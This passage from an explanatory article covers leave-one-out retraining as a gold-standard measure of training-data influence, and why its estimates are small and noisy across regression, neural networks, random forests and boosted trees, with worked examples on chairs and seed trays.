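# Leave-one-out retraining as a measure of training-data influence: why its estimates are small and noisy

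## What leave-one-out retraining measures

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much one training example affects a machine-learning model's prediction. A learning algorithm takes a set of examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and adjusts a model until its outputs fit those answers. A researcher deletes one example, runs the same algorithm from scratch on the rest, and compares the new model's prediction with the old one's. Statisticians were already doing this with regression lines in the 1970s. The wider field of tracing a model's behaviour back to its data is now called training data attribution.

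The comparison needs a number, and the usual one is the loss, a score for how wrong a prediction is (the squared error, for instance). Let $D$ be the training set, $A(D)$ the model that algorithm $A$ produces from it, $z_i$ the example to remove, and $z_t$ the target example, meaning the one whose prediction or loss needs explaining. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on $z_t$ is then

$$\Delta(z_i, z_t) = \ell\big(z_t;\, A(D \setminus \{z_i\})\big) - \ell\big(z_t;\, A(D)\big).$$

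The effect is positive if the loss rose when the example was removed, which means the example was helping, and negative if the example was hurting. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, use the same sign convention and call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in their review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, instead score the effect of giving an example more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the sign convention first.

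People want this number partly to explain predictions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by asking why a system made a particular prediction, and look for the answer in the training data instead of inside the model. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, add that a person affected by an automated decision might contest it by pointing to poor data behind it. The number is also useful for cleaning datasets. Large datasets often come from web scrapes with labels by non-expert crowd workers, and an example that raises the loss on many targets is worth checking. Brophy and colleagues cite a medical-imaging project that automatically reduced the weight of examples with outlying influence scores and got more accurate models as a result. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025),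 in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, list data valuation and copyright questions among the uses, and both need some account of what each example contributed.

### Four chairs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A second-hand furniture store has four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall, respectively. A straight line fitted to these four points has a slope of about 5.1 cm per kilogram and an intercept of about 44 cm. For a new 10 kg chair, the line predicts a height of about 95 cm, while the actual height is 100 cm.

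Without the small chair, the other three lie exactly on a line with a slope of 10, and the prediction for the new chair moves to 100 cm. With squared error as the loss, the loss on the new chair falls from 22.8 to zero, so the leave-one-out effect of the small chair is −22.8. Refitting without each of the others in turn completes the picture:

| Chair removed | Slope (cm per kg) | Predicted height of the 10 kg chair (cm) | Leave-one-out effect (cm²) |
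|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 95.2 | – |
| 3 kg, 60 cm | 10.0 | 100.0 | −22.8 |
| 8.5 kg, 85 cm | 5.2 | 96.5 | −10.3 |
| 9 kg, 90 cm | 5.1 | 95.3 | −0.7 |
| 9.5 kg, 95 cm | 4.8 | 93.6 | +18.5 |

A leave-one-out effect depends on the target example and the rest of the dataset, as well as on the training example that was removed. The first of these effects therefore doesn't prove that the small chair is bad data, and it may be a perfectly good stool. If the target were a second stool of the same size, the full model would predict 59.6 cm, which is nearly right, while the model without the small chair would predict 30 cm. The effect of the small chair would then be about +900.

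### The gold standard and its price

Researchers regularly call leave-one-out retraining the gold standard of influence estimation because it involves no approximation. It removes a training example, retrains the model without it, and records the result. It works with any learning algorithm, since it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the method's biggest strength as being simple enough for even laypeople to understand. Designers of faster methods have therefore tended to grade their estimates by how well they match leave-one-out results.

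Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every training example takes one retraining per example. A training set of four chairs needs four small fits. Koh and Liang used 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, for which a complete set of effects would take 55,000 retrainings. Anyone who saves all the retrained models can then compute effects on a new target with fairly little computation, by running each model on it. For a large neural network, however, even one retraining may be infeasible.

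### Influence functions

The cost is why most people reach for a substitute, and the best-known substitute is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought into deep learning. It replaces deletion with a derivative. Instead of removing $z_i$, suppose its weight in the average training loss drops by a small amount $\epsilon$. The best-fitting parameters $\theta$ shift slightly in response, and calculus gives the rate of that shift without any retraining. Removal corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so multiplying the rate by $1/n$ gives an estimate of the full change:

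$$\Delta(z_i, z_t) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i).$$

The gradient on the right measures how strongly the removed example pulled on the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move, and so how much the data as a whole limit the shift. The gradient on the left converts the shift into a change in the target's loss. Many papers drop the factor $1/n$ because it doesn't affect rankings.

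The derivation requires the loss to be twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the parameters to be at that point. Retraining on a given dataset can then end at only one set of parameters. Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual changes in loss using logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets these conditions. They picked one misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The predictions closely matched the actual changes.

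Even so, the conditions only guarantee that the derivative is right, and removal is a finite step. The chairs meet all the conditions, and the estimate still fails. For the small chair, the formula gives −0.6, where refitting gave −22.8. For the 8.5 kg chair it gives −8.4, which makes that chair look like the most harmful of the four. The estimate fails because the small chair has a leverage of about 0.986. Leverage is a number $h$ between 0 and 1 that measures how far a point can pull a regression line towards itself. The small chair has already pulled the line to within 0.4 cm of itself, so its gradient makes it look harmless. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that, for linear regression where the target is the removed example itself, the influence function contains $h$ where the leave-one-out calculation contains $h/(1-h)$. The two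 are almost equal for most points in a big dataset, but for the small chair they are 0.986 and 72.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes a better approximation for such cases, the Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed example before taking the step. When fitting a straight line with squared error, this gives exactly the retrained model. It takes more computation because every removal needs a new Hessian inverse, unless the model has a convenient form.

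Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that leave-one-out retraining and influence functions differ in more than accuracy. Leave-one-out retraining removes an example and trains the model again, while an influence function reweights the example infinitesimally and re-optimises near the original solution. The two give nearly the same answer when the loss has one lowest point and each example carries little weight, but the models people most want to explain rarely meet these conditions.

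### How boosted trees and neural networks learn

Gradient-boosted decision trees are a standard choice for data in tables. The model starts from a constant, typically the average of the training answers. The algorithm then grows a small tree that sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether income is above 40,000. It gives each leaf a value that reduces the current errors of the examples in it. Each later tree does the same for the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction for a target is the starting constant plus the value of the leaf it falls into in each tree. Leaf values vary smoothly with the data, but splits can change abruptly because the algorithm picks the candidate with the best score.

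A neural network has a fixed layout and many adjustable weights. Training starts with random weights, shuffles the examples, and processes them in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. Training stops after some number of passes through the data, usually before reaching an exact minimum. The loss surface has many low points, and which one the network approaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches.

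### Two kinds of noise

Training a neural network twice on identical data gives two different models, with different losses on the same target, so the definition at the start was wrong to assume that $A(D)$ is one particular model. Initialisation, batch order and hardware all contribute to this variation, which is called training noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models, with the dataset determining the distribution.

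It follows that the leave-one-out effect is itself a random variable. A single measurement subtracts one draw from another, and Nguyen and colleagues found that for neural networks the noise in the difference often exceeds the effect. Giving both runs the same random seed, as K and Søgaard do in their definition, makes the measurement repeatable, but another seed may still produce another answer. The quantity that does not depend on the luck of a run is the expected leave-one-out effect, which Wang and colleagues define, with $\xi$ for all the randomness in training, as

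$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\ell(z_t;\, A(D \setminus \{z_i\}, \xi))\big] - \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\ell(z_t;\, A(D, \xi))\big].$$

Estimating a training sequence's effect means repeating both the full run and the leave-one-out run over many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, measured the effects of 50 training sequences on GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. It used 50 seeds, each with one full run and 50 runs that each left out one sequence, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Covering all 1,024 sequences in the training set the same way would have taken 51,250 runs.

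Averaging over runs can also hide a point's influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a small regression problem in which removing one point barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary far more between runs. That point hardly matters when measured by its expected effect, but anyone who needs a reproducible model would want to keep it.

Boosted trees can behave erratically even when training involves no randomness. With fixed settings and no random sampling of rows or columns, the algorithm always produces the same model from the same data. But if two candidate splits score 10.02 and 10.01, deleting one row can reverse their order. The tree then divides the data differently, which changes the errors left for every later tree to fit. This structural change is a true part of the leave-one-out effect, so a single retraining measures it exactly, and repeating the run with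 other seeds does not reduce it.

A jump of this kind counts as noise only for some purposes. It depends largely on how close the two scores were and little on any connection between the removed example and the target. Several fast methods for trees therefore adopt the fixed-structure assumption, which treats the splits as unchanged when an example is removed and lets only the leaf values change. Brophy and colleagues point out that without this assumption, one would have to consider every way each tree's structure might have changed.

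### One example or a group

Whether structural jumps matter depends largely on what the scores are for. If the aim is to find the one example whose removal changes a prediction most, leave-one-out retraining with a deterministic learner gives the right answer by definition. But people who clean or buy data usually want to choose a group of examples, and the ten best individual examples may not form the best group of ten. Trying every group is infeasible, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten examples from a thousand.

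A common shortcut for estimating the effect of removing a set of training points is to add up their separate leave-one-out effects. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, explicitly assumes that this sum roughly equals the effect of removing the whole set. K and Søgaard describe a simple case where the assumption fails. Suppose two near-identical points hold a classifier's decision boundary in place. Removing either one changes almost nothing, because the other still holds the boundary. Both points therefore get scores near zero, even though removing the pair moves the boundary completely.

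Adding individual effects also gives wrong answers for the chairs. The effects of removing the 3 kg and 8.5 kg chairs sum to −33.1, but removing both cannot lower the loss on the new chair by that much, because the loss started at 22.8 and cannot fall below zero. Once the small chair is removed, the remaining three lie on one line, so also removing the 9.5 kg chair does not change the prediction, and its effect drops from +18.5 to zero.

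## Why removing one example changes so little, above all in ensembles

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the mean $m$ of the $n$ training labels for every target. The labels sum to $nm$, so the mean without label $x_i$ is

$$\frac{nm - x_i}{n-1} = m + \frac{m - x_i}{n-1}.$$

If a model always predicts the mean of its $n$ training labels, removing one example moves the prediction away from that example's label by the label's distance from the mean divided by $n-1$. With 1,001 examples, removing a label 10 units above the mean lowers every prediction by 0.01. For a target 5 units above the mean, the squared error rises from 25 to 25.1001, so the leave-one-out effect is about 0.1, or 0.4% of the loss. With 100,001 examples, the effect would be only 0.001.

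### The same scaling for a smooth loss

Any model with a smooth, bowl-shaped loss behaves in much the same way, because the influence function multiplies two gradients and the inverse Hessian by $1/n$. Each gradient comes from a single example, and the Hessian is an average over the training set, so it changes less and less as the set grows. Doubling the dataset with similar examples therefore changes little except the factor $1/n$, and the effect roughly halves. For the model that predicts the mean, the two gradients are −10 and −20 and the Hessian is 2, so the formula gives 100/1,001, or 0.0999. The exact effect is 0.1001.

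When the training loss is at its minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, because otherwise a small change to the parameters could still lower the loss. The influence-function estimates for any one target therefore also sum to zero. For the four chairs, the estimates are −0.6, −8.4, −0.5 and +9.6, which sum to zero apart from rounding. So some training examples will look harmful to almost any target, even if the data are clean.

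Over many targets the helpful and harmful effects partly cancel, and the average effect is smaller still. Suppose a model's average test loss approaches a floor as the training set grows, and the excess over the floor is $c/n$. The last example then lowers the loss by

$$\frac{c}{n-1} - \frac{c}{n} = \frac{c}{n(n-1)},$$

which is roughly $c/n^2$. If 10,000 examples bring the loss to within 0.01 of its floor, the last of them contributed about a millionth.

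Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, rely on this shrinkage in an algorithm for valuing data. They add training examples in random order, retrain after each addition, and credit each example with the improvement it brings. Once the score is within a set tolerance of the score from training on the full dataset, they stop retraining and credit the remaining examples with zero. Leave-one-out retraining measures every example as if it were added last, after the point where their algorithm stops retraining.

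All this assumes many examples per parameter. In linear regression, the leverages of the training points sum to the number of fitted coefficients, so the average leverage is that number divided by $n$. With 20 coefficients and 10,000 rows, the average is 0.002. With two coefficients (a slope and an intercept) and four chairs, it is 0.5, which is why removing one chair could change the line so much.

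### Redundant examples

When two near-identical training examples together determine where a decision boundary lies, removing either one has an effect near zero, and if they are exact copies, the effect can be exactly zero. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier gives each target the label of its nearest training example. If the two nearest are identical cats and the next is a dog, removing one cat leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing both changes it to "dog".

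Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, give a larger example, a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest training points. They scored it on two test points, one near the boundary between the classes and one far from it. Only three training points had non-zero leave-one-out values. A three-to-two vote on the test point near the boundary would produce that number, because the result flips only if one of the three majority points is removed and a point from the other class replaces it. When Zhang and colleagues duplicated every training point, all the leave-one-out values became zero.

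The copying guarantees this result. After it, the five voters are two copies of the nearest original point, two of the second nearest and one of the third. If any voter is removed, the other copy of the third point replaces it, so the three originals still have two, two and one votes in some order. Any two originals that agree therefore have at least three of the five votes. With two classes, at least two of the three must agree, so their label always wins and no single removal can change it.

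The zeros also depend on the metric. Zhang and colleagues counted each prediction as right or wrong. They also describe a graded score, the share of neighbours with the correct label, which removing one copy could still change by a fifth. Test-set accuracy is also coarse. With 1,000 test examples, the number Ghorbani and Zou used in several experiments, it can change only in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

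*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that every leave-one-out effect in a dataset can be exactly zero. In its simplified setting, the data fall into distinct kinds, or modes, and a model gets a mode right once the training set contains at least one example of it. The loss is the total weight of the missing modes. If every mode has two or more examples, removing any one example leaves every mode covered, so the loss doesn't change. Choosing the "top ten" examples by leave-one-out effect then means breaking ties arbitrarily. The Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the data could arrive, instead divides a mode's weight equally among its examples. Four examples of a mode with weight 0.2 would get 0.05 each.

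*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small neural network trained on eight points in clusters. Removing one member of a larger cluster did not move the decision boundary. Only the point that formed a cluster by itself had a non-zero leave-one-out value.

Large real datasets are highly redundant too. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, removed a random 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Test accuracy fell by only about 2.6 percentage points, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of a point per image removed.

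Near-copies of an example also reduce its measured effect. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 instances of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came in groups of five, each with an original and four versions that had one token (a word or part of a word) swapped in the answer. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.495 for a record with near-copies.

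The models had nevertheless learned the records with near-copies better than unique records. When given only the question, they produced answers that matched the true answers about five times as closely, by a standard measure of text overlap. Leave-one-out retraining on the full set would probably have found an even smaller effect than 0.495, because a record's four near-copies would always remain in the training set. In this experiment each training set was a random half, so all four near-copies were missing about one time in sixteen, and in those runs the record mattered as much as a unique one.

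Meeus and colleagues also found natural cases in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One picture had an influence of 0.6680 on the model's prediction for that picture, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on the same prediction.

### Forests average the effect away

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on its own bootstrap sample of $n$ examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the $n$ training examples. Averaging models over resampled data is called bagging. Each draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/n$, so the whole sample misses it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. For large $n$ this is close to $1/e$, so about 37% of the trees are trained without that example.

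In a regression forest, each tree predicts the mean label of the training examples in the target's leaf. This is a weighted average of all the training labels, with a weight of $1/k$ for each of the $k$ examples in the leaf and zero for the rest. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its weights also sum to one, and the average weight across the $n$ training examples is $1/n$. Examples that resemble the target tend to get larger weights because they share its leaf more often.

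If removing an example leaves the splits unchanged, the prediction moves by roughly the example's weight times the distance between its label and the prediction. With 1,000 training examples, removing one of average weight whose label is one unit from the prediction moves the prediction by about 0.001. Removing an example at the same distance with 20 times the average weight moves it by about 0.02.

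Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, use an identity that holds even when the splits do change. Imagine a forest with infinitely many trees. Removing an example and growing the forest again, with samples of the same size, gives the same prediction as averaging only the trees whose samples missed that example. Let $p$ be the share of samples that contain the example, which is about 63% for bootstrap samples. Let $a$ be the average prediction of the trees that saw it, and $b$ the average of the trees that did not. Then

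$$\underbrace{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}_{\text{full forest}} \;-\; \underbrace{b}_{\text{without the example}} = p\,(a-b).$$

A single tree's prediction may change a lot when an example is removed, but the forest's prediction changes by only 63% of the average difference between trees trained with the example and trees trained without it.

Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee for bagging any learning algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Soloff and colleagues call an algorithm $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if, for every training set of size $n$ and every target, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the training examples would change the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ when removed. Bagging with infinitely many samples meets this condition whenever

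$$\delta \varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4n}\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{q}{(1-p)^2}\right).$$

Here $q$ measures how much one example's presence in a sample reduces another's chance of being included, and its term is negligible for large bootstrap samples. Since $p/(1-p)$ is then about 1.72, at most about $0.43/\varepsilon^2$ examples can each change a given prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ when removed. That means at most 43 examples for a change of more than 0.1, and at most one for a change of more than 0.5. These limits do not depend on the size of the training set.

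The guarantee must hold even for the worst algorithm someone could bag. For a fixed $\delta$, the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a forest with typical effects near $1/n$ is well within it. Soloff and colleagues also construct an algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so tightening the theorem much would require more assumptions about the algorithm. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the theorem from one removed example to several.

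Soloff and colleagues also tested the theorem in simulations. In one, with 500 examples and 40 features, a single regression tree allowed to grow up to 50 levels deep was highly unstable when they removed examples one at a time. Averaging 10,000 such trees, each grown on a random half of the data, brought the changes within the theorem's guarantee. They connect this with an earlier finding by the statistician Yves Grandvalet that bagging reduces the weight of highly influential points, which can't affect the trees grown without them.

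### The noise of a finite forest

Real forests have a limited number of trees, so the random choice of samples adds training noise. Suppose nine in ten trees vote "yes" on a target. Coded as 1 or 0, a single vote has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The average of 500 independent votes has a standard deviation of $0.3/\sqrt{500}$, about 0.013.

Leave-one-out retraining compares two forests. If they are grown independently, the noise in the difference between their shares of "yes" votes is about 0.019. In a training set of 1,000, removing a "no" example of average weight raises the share of "yes" votes by about 0.0009, and removing a "yes" example lowers it by about 0.0001. The noise is around 20 times the larger effect. Reducing it to 0.0009 would take about 220,000 trees in each forest, and that number grows with the square of the training set's size.

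Deleting the example from the existing samples instead of drawing new ones removes some of this noise. The 37% of trees that never contained the example come out identical if all other random choices are the same, so they add nothing to the difference. In the remaining trees, losing one example can still change a split and the splits below it.

Soloff and colleagues give a version of their theorem for finite forests too. With $B$ trees, it adds

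$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{B}\log\frac{4}{\delta'}}$$

to the permitted change $\varepsilon$, and $\delta'$ to the fraction of examples allowed to exceed it. For 500 trees and $\delta' = 0.05$, the addition is 0.13, which is far above the effects that anyone would hope to measure. To keep the guarantee for an infinite forest at roughly the same level, they need about as many trees as training examples, and they consider that unrealistic in most practical cases.

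### Boosted trees dilute it within a leaf

Boosting adds its trees together instead of averaging them, so growing more trees does not by itself dilute an example's effect. With the splits held fixed, most of the dilution happens inside the leaves. Brophy and colleagues give a general formula for leaf values, and if the loss is half the squared error it becomes

$$\theta = \eta\, \frac{\sum_j r_j}{k + \lambda}.$$

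The sum runs over the $k$ training examples in the leaf, and $r_j$ is the residual of example $j$, the error left by the earlier trees. The learning rate $\eta$ shrinks each step, and the regularisation constant $\lambda$ pulls leaf values towards zero.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no regularisation, a leaf whose 50 residuals average 0.4 has a value of 0.0400. Removing an example with a residual of 2.0 reduces the sum of the residuals from 20 to 18 and leaves 49 examples, so the leaf value becomes 0.0367. The prediction for every target in the leaf falls by about 0.0033.

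Later trees can repeat the change. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, describe an extreme case in which the same groups of examples share a leaf in every round. Removing an example then affects only its own group. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the group's prediction and its mean label, so after $T$ rounds the predictions with and without the example differ by

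$$0.0327 \times (1 - 0.9^T).$$

The change is 0.021 after 10 rounds and 0.0325 after 50, with a limit of about 0.033. The limit comes from the same formula for a mean, $(0.4 - 2.0)/49$, with the group's size in place of the dataset's. A lower learning rate or more regularisation would delay the change without altering its limit. If the full model's prediction for a target in this group is 0.5 too low, removing the example raises the target's squared error from 0.250 to 0.284 once training has converged, a leave-one-out effect of +0.034.

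A change of 0.033 is much larger than the $1/n$ scaling might suggest for a training set of, say, 10,000 examples. But only about one target in 200 would fall into this leaf, and predictions for the rest would not change. Averaged over all targets, the change is about 0.00016, which is again the removed label's distance from the mean, 1.6, divided by 10,000.

Real trees usually regroup the examples from one round to the next. After the first tree, the removal has slightly changed the residuals of the 49 remaining examples, which changes the values of the leaves they enter next. Those leaf values then change the residuals of other examples. Through this process, which Brophy and colleagues call the cascade effect, a removal can affect targets that never shared a leaf with the removed example. All these calculations keep the splits fixed, but in practice a removal can also change a split abruptly.

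Examples that the model already predicts well have little effect on later trees. With yes-or-no labels and the usual log loss, each example contributes its label minus its predicted probability to the numerator of the leaf formula. An example that the model gets right with 99% confidence contributes 0.01 in absolute value, while one it gets wrong with the same confidence contributes 0.99.

### Rare and memorised examples

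An example with a small residual can still have a large leave-one-out effect. If the other examples predict its label well, removing it changes little. But if the model fitted the example individually, as the line did with the 3 kg chair, removing it can make the model's prediction for it much worse.

Averaging gives only limited protection against this. Soloff and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts 1 if the target's input appears in its training data and 0 otherwise. With bootstrap bagging, removing a training example lowers this algorithm's prediction for that example's input from about 0.63 to zero. Their theorem allows such cases because, when all the inputs are different, only one example can have that effect on any given target.

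Feldman and Zhang define the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a neural network labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. This is the expected leave-one-out effect of an example on itself, when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. They estimated it by training thousands of networks on random subsets, each with 70% of the data. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25.

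These estimates can overstate the effect of removing an image from the full dataset. An image with one exact duplicate has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, but the duplicate is missing from about 30% of the subsets, so the image could still score around 0.3. Some images near the thresholds may be of this kind.

Far fewer training images had a large effect on a test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of labelling the test image correctly by at least 0.15:

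| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in those pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

CIFAR-100 contains five million pairs of a training and a test image from the same class, so only about one in 5,000 met both conditions. Of the pairs that did, those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. The rest, more than 80% of the qualifying pairs, mostly looked very similar but did not come from the same series. MNIST had few qualifying pairs, which is consistent with its many examples per class and the limited variety among handwritten digits.

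Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and retrained. Average test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The removed images had therefore mattered mostly for a small number of test images that resembled them.

Feldman and Zhang explain this by the long tail of natural data. A dataset contains many rare kinds of example, some of which appear only once in the training set. A network can handle such a kind only by memorising its single example. But it can't easily tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it memorises both. Feldman and Zhang found atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled examples among the images with high scores. A large effect of an example on itself is therefore a poor guide to whether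 the example is worth keeping.

Later experiments also find the largest effects among unique examples. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, the most influential record for a unique target had on average about nine times as much influence as the second most influential. For targets with near-copies, the ratio was only 1.3. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports on 100 models, each trained on a random 80% of 40,000 examples, in which some handwritten 9s were deliberately rare. Including one of these rare 9s in training lowered the loss on it by 2.41 on average. The effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38. Each of the ten most memorised 9s appeared exactly once in the full training set.

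*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests the effect of suppressing memorisation during training, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, which suggests that networks rely on memorisation even for classes with several dozen examples. In larger classes, suppressing memorisation sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes did not. The experiment did not remove images one at a time, so it does not measure leave-one-out effects.

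## How removing one example restructures boosted trees

When removing an example changes a split in a boosted model, the leave-one-out effect can be far larger than an estimate based on leaf values alone, and can even have the opposite sign.

### A near-tied split

To choose a split, the algorithm scores each candidate by its gain, the amount by which the split reduces the training error. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, give a general formula, which for squared error becomes

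$$\text{Gain} = \frac{S_L^2}{n_L} + \frac{S_R^2}{n_R} - \frac{S^2}{n}.$$

Here $S_L$ and $S_R$ are the sums of the residuals on the two sides of the split, $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of examples on those sides, and $S$ and $n$ are the totals before splitting.

Suppose a gardener has ten trays of seeds. Four get 10 ml of water a day, and none of their seeds germinate. Two get 20 ml, and 51% of the seeds in each germinate. Four get 30 ml, and all their seeds germinate. A boosted model predicts the germination rate from the amount of water, using two trees with one split each, a learning rate of 1 and no regularisation. The target is another tray that gets 20 ml, in which 60% of the seeds germinate.

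For the first tree, a split between 10 and 20 ml has a gain of 16,800, and a split between 20 and 30 ml has a gain of 16,534. The algorithm chooses the split between 10 and 20 ml, so the 20 ml trays share a leaf with the 30 ml trays and get a prediction of 83.7%, which is much too high. The second tree corrects part of the error by splitting between 20 and 30 ml. The final prediction for the target is 72.8%.

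Without one of the 10 ml trays, the two gains are 14,000 and 14,080, so the order reverses. The first tree now groups the 20 ml trays with the three remaining 10 ml trays and predicts 20.4% for all of them. This changes the residuals of the 20 ml trays after the first tree from −32.7 to +30.6. The second tree therefore splits between 10 and 20 ml and raises the prediction for the target, but only to 30.6%. The target's squared error rises from 163 to 864, a leave-one-out effect of +701.

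Nothing in this training is random, so repeating it gives +701 again. More trees would shrink the jump, because repeated splits at the same two places eventually fit all three groups of trays. Real datasets have many more candidate splits, and changing an early split can change the splits in later trees.

### How often splits change

A split will usually survive a removal if its gain is clearly larger than that of any rival. Lin and colleagues, who update trained models when data are added or removed, call a split robust if its gain is more than $1/(1-\lambda)$ times that of any rival, where $\lambda$ is the share of the data removed. Removing one tray in ten therefore requires a lead of 11%, and the winning split above led by only 1.6%. For one example in 10,000, a lead of 0.01% is enough. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a split will survive every removal, since a single outlier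 may supply most of its gain.

In one set of experiments, deleting one example usually left the best split at a node unchanged. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, likewise write that the gap between the best and second-best splits is usually bigger than one example's effect.

But an ensemble has many splits. For Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, Brophy and colleagues used a model with 100 trees of up to 31 leaves each, which allows up to 3,000 splits. If removing an example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each of 3,000 splits, it would change about three on average.

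Splits deep in a tree are more fragile because fewer examples reach them. Under the formula from Lin and colleagues, a split at a node with 20 examples needs a lead of about 5%. Brophy and Lowd saw the effect of depth in a forest trained on bank-marketing data. They compared deleting random examples with repeatedly deleting whichever of 1,000 candidates forced the most rebuilding. The second method caused more rebuilding than the first, and the difference was greatest at the deeper levels.

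Removing an example is also less likely to change a tree's choice of split when the tree compares fewer candidates. *DynFrs* (2024), a method for deleting data from random forests, uses trees that compare around 5 to 20 candidates per feature, while an ordinary tree might compare more than 100,000.

In a random forest, a changed split affects only the part of the tree below it. In boosting, it also affects every later tree.

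### Keeping the splits fixed

LeafRefit, a method by Sharchilev and colleagues, relies on the fixed-structure assumption. It deletes the example from its leaf in the first tree and recalculates the leaf values. It then uses the new predictions to update the other examples' residuals, recalculates the second tree's leaf values from those residuals, and continues this way through the last tree.

LeafRefit therefore differs from leave-one-out retraining only in that the splits cannot change. For the seed trays, the difference is large. If one 10 ml tray is removed but both splits stay in place, the prediction for the target falls only from 72.8% to 70.6%. That is closer to the true 60%, so LeafRefit gives the removed tray a score of −51, meaning it was slightly harmful, whereas under retraining it is the most helpful kind of tray in the dataset.

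Sharchilev and colleagues measured how much this matters on the Adult dataset. They divided the training examples by whether removing them changed the structure of the trees, and drew 2,000 from each group. Within each group, they compared LeafRefit's ranking with that from full retraining, using a score that focuses on the top 100 places and equals 1 for perfect agreement. LeafRefit scored 1.00 where the structure stayed the same and 0.10 where it changed. Structural change after a single removal can't have been rare, since at least 2,000 examples caused it.

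Brophy and colleagues found the same disagreement in a broader comparison. On average across their datasets and four boosting libraries, leave-one-out scores correlated only weakly with those of every other method they tried, including LeafRefit.

LeafRefit isn't much of a shortcut in practice. On a dataset of dry beans, Brophy and colleagues needed about 37 hours to score all the training examples for one target with LeafRefit, and about 1.2 hours by retraining. LeafRefit is more useful as a control. If it and leave-one-out retraining give different examples the highest scores, the reason must be that only retraining lets the structure of the trees change.

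### Removing examples one at a time

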